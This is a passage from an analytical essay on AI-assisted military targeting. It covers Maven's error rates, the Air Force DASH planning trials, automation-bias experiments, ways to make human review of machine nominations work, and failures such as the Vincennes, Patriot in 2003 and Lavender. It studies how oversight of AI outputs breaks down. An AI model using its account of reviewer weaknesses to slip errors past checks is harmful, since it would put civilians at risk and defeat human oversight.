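A second source of evidence can raise precision a lot. Frank Whitworth, who then led the NGA, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data. Suppose a second sensor examines the 585 nominations and, like the first, passes 90 percent of real targets and 5 percent of everything else. That leaves 81 correct nominations and about 25 false ones, so precision rises from 15 to 76 percent, but nine more real targets are missed. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes.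 A radar that can't tell steel pipes from steel rails would do little to protect the repair crew outside the port.

Long after Maven reached Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of the 500 square kilometres around the port would yield 5,000 of them. Three analysts could search the same area unaided in an eight-hour shift, or 24 hours of work in total. The software would save them time only if they could dismiss each false detection in about 17 seconds or less. They could dismiss many that quickly, such as a rock or a shed, but a truck with pipes on its roof would take longer.

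### How well Maven recognises things

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports accuracy of about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent reports that the task was to identify a tank from various kinds of imagery, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

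These figures omit most of the information needed for the base-rate example. They don't show how many other objects Maven mistook for tanks, or how long the soldiers had to look. If the soldiers studied each image for several minutes, the 84 percent figure may be a poor guide to how they would do with ten seconds.

Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets if it searches more images. Suppose a region contains 300 tanks and the analysts have time to check only a tenth of the images. If they recognise 84 percent of the tanks they see, they find about 25. Software that checks every image and recognises 60 percent finds 180, and it still finds 90 if snow reduces that rate to 30 percent. This strengthens the case for letting software do the first search, though it might also produce thousands of false detections.

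Older reports show that the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The reports may describe different places and months, but both could also be true of one system. For instance, the detector in the example finds 90 percent of targets, but 85 percent of its nominations are false.

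The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure for Maven. Pierson, using information up to January 2026, calls computer vision mature and refers to models that outperform people at detection, but gives no error rates. MeriTalk reports that by 2025 the NGA had begun to accredit imagery models against formal criteria, with a standard document describing each one, and had accredited two. Image recognition has improved quickly since 2024, so 60 percent very likely understates accuracy on clear images today.

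Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where equipment is out in the open. His company's systems are not Maven, and he gave an impression rather than a test result, but an army that practises on parked, uncovered vehicles will overestimate its software's accuracy.

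### The Air Force's trials

Software that proposes courses of action needs a different kind of test, because several plans may be good and there is no labelled right answer. The US Air Force has run such tests since April 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each lasts about two weeks in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of military programmers write tools for one step of the work, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, try the tools in a simulated war.

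The first trial covered the step of deciding which actions against something on the map were possible, permissible and desirable. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people.

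That is a useful result for about a week of programming. But the crews did the unaided run first, so they had also had practice by the time they got the tools. A fairer design would give half the crews the tools first and take them away for the second run.

The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were unworkable. For example, Claude said, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view.

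Other accounts of the same trial give different numbers. Cutting sixteen minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, called the recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. An airman quoted in the same article put the unaided process at about ten minutes. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports 30 times as many options, but ten options is only about three times as many as three. The figures may come from different tools or runs, but no single one is a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

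Accuracy was again about the same as people's. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent, a forecast that is probably reasonable.

The eight seconds also leave out the time a person needs to check the output. Suppose a battle manager takes a minute to check each option. Checking ten options then takes ten minutes, and most of the time saved is lost. If 70 percent of the options are workable and the manager stops at the first one that is, the average is 1.4 checks (1 ÷ 0.7), and the whole job takes about a minute and a half. The tool therefore saves the most time when the manager takes the first workable plan and the least when the manager compares all the options, even though the Air Force presents the extra options as a main benefit. Two companies' tools each produced more than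 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Nobody will read 300 plans, so the validity of the top two or three matters more than the average across all 300.

### The 97 percent result

In the third trial, in September 2025, seven teams built tools that generate whole plans, including routes, fuel, risks and supporting aircraft, for American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

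A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is between the best of several tools and typical people, and picking the tool with the highest score exaggerates how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 percent chance of being valid, the top score would on average be nearly 90 percent through luck alone. A like-for-like comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, and then retest the winner on new problems.

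The people were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, cyber operations and jamming, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of how well each weapon worked. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97 percent tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

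The 48 percent is a single measurement of people under stress doing an unfamiliar job in an hour. It doesn't measure how well experienced planners would do on problems they know, or how much the same crews would improve with a second hour. The result is still good evidence for the narrower claim that software with the right data in the right form can consider more of it at once than a hurried person can. Real staffs do face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and a tool that helps them in those conditions is worth having.

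Weather got little attention in the September trial. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The trial was therefore a weak test for the kind of mistake Claude reported from the July trial, a plan that looks sensible but would fail because of cloud. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail to account for the weather.

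Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that units can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. If each step were 97 percent reliable and the errors were independent, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors. People would catch some of those errors, but the one-minute figure doesn't include the time that would take. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

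A "tactically valid" plan can still be unlawful or unwise. A plan to bomb the repair crew's truck outside the port could have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a clear sky. It would count as a good answer to the question of how to hit the truck, which is the kind of question the September trial tested.

Most of these numbers come from Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers who run the programme. These sources leave out how many plans were scored, how much results varied between crews, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Those details would fit in a page or two, and without them an outsider can't tell how far to trust the comparison.

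### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three steps it had tested separately, in a trial called MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, a second matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the attack would need. Each run used tools from three teams, and Air Force software passed data between the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

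Linking tools is a harder test than running one because an early error becomes the next tool's input. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three are right 73 percent of the time. MASH was a chance to measure this, but the Air Force has released no accuracy figure. When DefenseScoop reported on the trial in July, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends showed a large gain in speed.

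The one concrete number comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that a task that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before now took about a fifth or a sixth of that (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). By then the team had a week of practice as well as the tools. The number and quality of plans also rose in the second week, after programmers sitting behind the operators had acted on the operators' complaints. The final results therefore come partly from the same people and problems that shaped the tool. Testing it with a new crew and a new scenario would give a better idea of how it would perform elsewhere.

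Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, a U.S. Air Force article, dates another DASH trial to July 2026. The rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario, which is a good way to test whether a tool keeps recommending what the old rules allowed. Software recorded how each run went, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to operators and programmers at once. The article doesn't include any of these measurements.

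*Air Force advances AI tools*, in the Dayton Daily News, reports that Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force psychologist who helped to lead the trials, expects human-machine teams to outperform any person or machine working alone. She may be right, but the 97 percent result can't settle the question, because it compares the software's plans with people's plans. In the earlier experiment on a simulated control task, people and software that generated options together did worse than either did alone. Testing Frost's prediction would require runs with people alone, with software alone and with both, using the same problems and scoring the plan that finally goes forward. The July trial included at least the runs with people alone and with both.

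## Checking whether human review catches machine errors

A human-machine team can do better than its software only if the person notices when the software is wrong. A reviewer who can only approve or reject nominations can't create a false one, but people earlier in the process may take more risks once they know that someone will check their work. In the detector example, the high threshold produced 99 false nominations and the medium one 495. Suppose a force moves from the high threshold to the medium one because it now has a reviewer, who catches 80 percent of the false nominations. The force may find more real targets, but 99 false nominations still get through, as many as at the high threshold with no reviewer.

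Even 80 percent may be optimistic. Researchers have run several experiments, mostly with students or members of the public, on how well people catch a machine's errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a water-main crew because the screen labels their truck a launcher. A reviewer makes an error of omission by concluding that a street is empty because the map shows no civilian markers. Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again.

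People can also reject correct machine output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine could therefore help them catch its errors but also make them reject more correct output.

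Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms. Their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experienced radiologists did better but still followed bad advice.

Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cut wrong nominations from ten in a hundred to five, but reviewers who now rarely saw a mistake caught 60 percent of them instead of 80, two wrong nominations in every hundred would get through, the same number as before.

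### Reversing a strike decision on random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow bad advice about a simulated drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random opinion, which contradicted the participant half the time. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

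In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot contradicted them. In the second, 423 American adults recruited online did so in 67 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent after contradictory advice, and the online group's fell from 65 percent to 41 percent. Students who reversed their answers remained unconvinced, with average confidence staying just under 50 out of 100.

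These participants could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol had disappeared by the time they had to decide and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and thinks an adviser is more capable can sensibly defer, so the results don't show that people will follow a machine against clear evidence.

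Real reviewers may often be in the same position, though. A reviewer with only one blurred picture and the label "launcher" can't do much to test the label unless they can, for example, phone the town's water company and find out about the repair crew. An evaluator should therefore check what information the reviewer can get that the software did not already use.

More reassuringly, participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants doubted that a robot could make moral judgments, and none reported following its advice blindly. But these self-reports are weaker evidence of independence than how often people change their answers.

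### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger test with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. A human analyst or an AI then offered a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

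People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the differences are small, and switching is not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

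In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

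The cadets also did better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain it. West Point's training is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not test it, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did.

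Both groups could compare the easier pictures with a guide, which may partly explain why they followed bad advice much less often than Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on memory. A targeting file is rarely that easy to check. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, not officers who had run a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar tests of non-commissioned officers and officers in mid-career or later. There seem to be no comparable figures yet for serving officers.

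### The same reviewer with ten times the work

A reviewer on shift has to keep making such decisions, often at a pace that someone else sets. A hypothetical reviewer has 500 minutes to examine 100 nominations, ten of them wrong. At five minutes each, the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and misses two. New software then produces 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong. The reviewer still has 500 minutes, or 30 seconds for each nomination, and catches 20 percent of the errors, so 80 get through.

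| Arrangement | Wrong nominations | Time for each review | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nominations, one reviewer | 10 | 5 minutes | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 nominations, ten reviewers | 100 | 5 minutes | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 nominations, one reviewer | 100 | 30 seconds | 20% | 80 |

When nominations increase tenfold, mistakes increase 40-fold, from 2 to 80. With ten careful reviewers there would be only 20 mistakes, so hurrying accounts for the other 60.

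The approval rate can rise because the reviewer is catching a smaller share of the errors. If the reviewer never rejects a correct nomination, careful review approves 92 of 100 nominations and hurried review approves 980 of 1,000. The software makes errors at the same rate in both cases, but a commander who sees approvals rise from 92 to 98 percent might conclude that it has improved.

Some commanders might still choose hurried review. One careful reviewer has time for only 100 of the 1,000 nominations and approves about 90 correct ones, while hurried review approves 900 correct ones. Hurried review therefore produces 810 more correct approvals and 78 more wrong ones, a ratio of about ten to one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong strike does. But the law requires all feasible checks on each target, and an attacker who had chosen the pace would find it hard to argue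 that five minutes of review was not feasible.

The catch rates in this example are invented, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found that time pressure makes people rely more on bad advice. In an online experiment, 316 American adults chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. When the AI didn't suggest the best medicine, participants who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same medicine 41 percent of the time without a timer and 59 percent with one.

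Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off. Participants who had worked with the timer kept working fast without it. Reviewers who learn to hurry in a crisis may therefore keep hurrying when they have more time.

Fatigue is likely to lower the catch rate further. Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after about half an hour, and a 500-minute shift lasts more than eight hours. If the reviewer of 100 nominations catches 80 percent of errors in the first half of the shift and 50 percent in the second, an average of 3.5 errors get through instead of two. A test that covers only the first hour would not detect this decline.

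### When a person improves on the software

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments outside the military that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. In tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as approving or rejecting a target does, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.27.

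The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, people with the AI beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers, for example, tested people on two tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

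*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same analysis showed no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the original pattern again in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

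This evidence does not show that armed forces would do better without reviewers. Most of these experiments measured average performance, but a targeting reviewer is there mainly to prevent one especially harmful kind of mistake. A reviewer who rejects some real launchers may lower the team's average score and still save lives. Software that outperforms people on test images may also do worse than people once snow covers the ground.

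The results suggest giving reviewers work they can do better than the software. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that the division of work may not be the cause. In targeting, software could search the images while a person checks the targets it nominates against sources it can't use, such as the water company.

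### Showing the advice later

One possible remedy is to delay the machine's advice so that people form their own impression first. Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) with 17 volunteers, who watched a virtual-reality drone flight over a dark landscape. As each object came into view, a marker turned red if an AI classified the object as a target and blue if not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer.

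One version of the AI gave advice instantly and was right 78 percent of the time. Another took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, volunteers were right in 50.2 percent of cases with instant advice and 61.1 percent with delayed advice.

The delay may well have helped, but the slower AI was also more reliable, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some volunteers may also have answered before the late advice appeared. The slower AI was wrong in only about 15 of each person's 150 trials.

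Volunteers scored 90.3 percent when the slower AI was right and 61.1 percent when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy with it was about 87 percent (0.90 × 90.3 + 0.10 × 61.1), compared with 90 percent for the AI alone. With the faster AI they scored about 79 percent, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone. The human check therefore improved overall accuracy little or not at all.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams of eight by combining the individual answers. When the AI was wrong, the teams with delayed advice were always right, but those with instant advice were right only 74 percent of the time, because the same wrong cue had misled many members. Real teams might talk and correct each other, but three reviewers who see the same wrong label offer less protection against error than three who start from different evidence.

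### Asking for the person's judgment first

A stricter version withholds the advice until the person has committed to an answer. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with the alien puzzles. Under time pressure, people gave the same answer as a wrong or second-best suggestion 44 percent of the time when they had answered first, compared with 59 percent when they saw the suggestion from the start.

However, people who answered first scored only slightly higher on average than the others (0.76 versus 0.74), a difference that could easily be chance. Over-reliance is only one source of mistakes, so reducing it doesn't guarantee better decisions overall. Having people answer first is more attractive in targeting, where approving a wrong nomination can be much worse than rejecting a right one.

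Holbrook's participants also answered first, but most of them still reversed their answers. The alien puzzles, by contrast, stayed on the screen, so people could recheck the evidence when the AI disagreed with them. Recording a first judgment probably helps most when the reviewer can recheck the evidence in the target file.

Having to answer first may also help some people more than others. Participants who relied heavily on the AI early in the session tended to do so later. In an exploratory analysis, their scores on hard puzzles rose from 55 to 70 percent when they had to answer first, while less reliant participants took longer and gained little. A unit could use test files to find out which reviewers benefit.

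### Displaying uncertainty

Putting a confidence score next to each label takes almost no time, but there is little evidence that it helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not. The score can also mislead reviewers, as it would have with the Air Force system that had 90 percent confidence but about 25 percent accuracy.

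Information about how thoroughly the software has been tested may be more useful. Cadets at West Point changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with either description. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them could not improve accuracy. In a real system, information about testing could improve accuracy, particularly if the screen gave a specific warning, such as that nobody had tested the model on half-hidden trucks in snow.

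### Inserting known errors

Supervisors can measure a reviewer's attention directly by adding target nominations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the estimate is also 80 percent, but the true rate could be from about 50 to 95 percent. Reviewing 50 planted errors at five minutes each takes more than four hours, which a unit could spread over several weeks.

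Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert, since Lyell and Coiera found fewer automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy varied. This evidence is indirect because the studies did not involve reviewing targets. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects every school bus labeled "tank" may still approve a truck with pipes on its roof.

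Reviewers will approve some of the planted nominations, so the system must make it impossible for any of them to become an order to strike. Running the test on a separate copy of the system is safer, but reviewers may pay more attention if they can tell it is a test.

### A second AI that raises objections

An opinion article in War on the Rocks proposes a second AI that would act as a "live red team", testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The proposal is not based on a trial.

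A second AI could let reviewers concentrate on the doubtful cases. If, in the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, the reviewer has 170 cases to examine and almost three minutes for each. If that is enough time to catch 80 percent of the errors among them, the reviewer catches 64, and 36 of the 100 errors get through instead of 80.

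How much a second AI helps depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, as with two sensors. If both learned from similar pictures, the second might flag 30 of 100 wrong nominations. Even if the reviewer catches 80 percent of those 30, 76 errors get through, and the reviewer may be more confident in the ones the second AI didn't flag because the two systems agreed. Before relying on a second AI, an evaluator should measure how many of the first one's actual errors it detects.

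The system should also record each objection and the reviewer's answer. War on the Rocks notes that investigators of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not have done so if an AI had nominated the target through a process nobody could trace.

### Whether questioning the machine uses up the time it saved

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's advice added more time than the advice saved. Under time pressure, people took 44 seconds per puzzle without AI, 41 seconds when they saw its advice from the start and 55 seconds when they had to answer first. But the AI made those who answered first much more accurate. They scored 0.76, compared with 0.51 for people without AI.

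The objection is strongest when the whole decision takes seconds. A ship's crew with 9 to 20 seconds to stop a missile can't spend another 14 seconds forming an independent view.

When software saves time on gathering data, analysts can spend some of that time checking the result and still work faster than before. In the earlier example, software cut an analyst's work on each file from an hour to five minutes. The analyst could spend another 15 minutes questioning the result and still finish three files an hour instead of one. But if the commander expects 12 files an hour, the analyst has no time to question any of them.

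## The record of fast targeting systems in war

Air-defence crews have supervised fast machines in combat since the 1980s, so they have the longest record of checking a machine's output within minutes or seconds. Most of that record comes from inquiries into disasters, which makes it much better evidence of how these systems fail than of how often they do.

### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

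On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track more than 100 objects at once. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

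Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recordings. Crew members had reported that the approaching aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. The recordings showed it climbing steadily to about 12,000 feet at an airliner's speed. The crew also believed the aircraft was sending a military identification code, but the recordings contained only a civilian one. An operator had probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

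The displays made these mistakes easier. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next reading.

The network that linked the ships also changed the airliner's track number from 4474, which the Vincennes had first assigned, to 4131. Fisher and Kingma's *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001) describes how the network then reused 4474 for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked what 4474 was doing could have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

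The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. Holding fire was also risky. A year earlier, the crew of the USS Stark had not fired on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and its missiles killed 37 American sailors.

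Time pressure doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, although he was not in a gun battle. Fogarty thought that stress had led the Vincennes crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. If so, they might have kept reporting a diving fighter even with another two minutes.

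The failure therefore came from people and displays, and the pace of events left little time to correct mistakes. A fixed rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the airliner, although an attacker could exploit such a rule. The Navy could have found the weakness beforehand by asking operators during a mock gunfight whether a particular aircraft was climbing.

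### Patriot in 2003

In Iraq, Patriot crews had the opposite problem. The machine's classifications were wrong, and the crews acted on them.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew thought the missile was heading towards them and fired, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little contact with anyone who could have corrected the classification. The board also faulted the software's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from around the world rather than only those Iraq might use.

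On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire. But the system was in auto-fire mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself.

Patriot also worked as intended against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Including the two friendly aircraft it hit, 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, struck the wrong target.

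The board pointed out that designers and trainers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. There were about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been wrong. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, there would have been about 41 false alarms, and more than four fifths of all alarms would have been wrong.

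Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The Army did not fix the problem properly or teach crews to expect it. The software's misclassifications were the main fault, but poor training and missing communications removed the best chances of catching them.

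In an earlier failure, a Patriot battery did not fire at an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The Patriot's software counted time in tenths of a second, which it could store only approximately, so its clock drifted the longer it ran. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in 1992 that the error had reached a third of a second after about 100 hours, so the radar searched for the Scud more than half a kilometre from the right place. Israeli users had reported two weeks before the attack that accuracy declined after eight hours of running. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

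### How Aegis crews trained, and what automation did well

Scharre thinks training explains much of the difference between Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in the years after the Vincennes. An Aegis captain and crew write rules, called doctrine, for what the system may do by itself and against which threats. Writing these rules and testing them in simulations gives them a good idea of what would make the system fire. They keep the fully automatic mode for extreme cases and can block firing with a switch. Hawley describes Patriot training as mostly rote drills that taught crews to trust the software, and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust it.

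The comparison is useful but not controlled, because a cruiser has a large team in its combat centre and months at sea to practise, while a few people run a Patriot battery from a van. Aegis crews have also made bad mistakes since, and understanding the software does not help much if a crew doesn't know where its own aircraft are. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighters returning to their carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both, hitting one. Its two aviators ejected safely. The Navy's investigation found, among other faults, that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its group.

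Automated defence has nevertheless saved many lives. American warships in the Red Sea shot down dozens of Houthi drones and missiles from late 2023, and in January 2024 the Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls Iran's opening barrage in 2026 the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of it, although it is unclear how much of the defence was automated. One drone went undetected and killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

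Fast targeting systems work best when an object's speed and path reveal what it is. Few things other than a missile fly toward a ship at several times the speed of sound. Radar does not in the same way reveal a building's purpose or whether a person belongs to an armed group, so success in air defence is weak evidence that other targeting decisions can be made as quickly.

### Lavender and Gospel

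The Israeli military has used software in Gaza to help target both buildings and people. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Abraham's articles in +972 Magazine, *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), rely on anonymous intelligence officers, and outsiders have not been able to inspect either system.

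Gospel's effect on output is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said Gospel produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that forces attacked half of them. In early November 2023 the military said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. Some of those targets came from older lists, so the figure doesn't measure Gospel's output.

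The military also said that Gospel's goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That is a poor measure of safety, because a reviewer who approves everything would produce the same complete match as one who checks every recommendation from a perfect machine.

The six sources for Abraham's article said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were linked to an armed group. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Other software signalled when a marked man had gone home, where his family would often be. The sources said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one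 junior militant.

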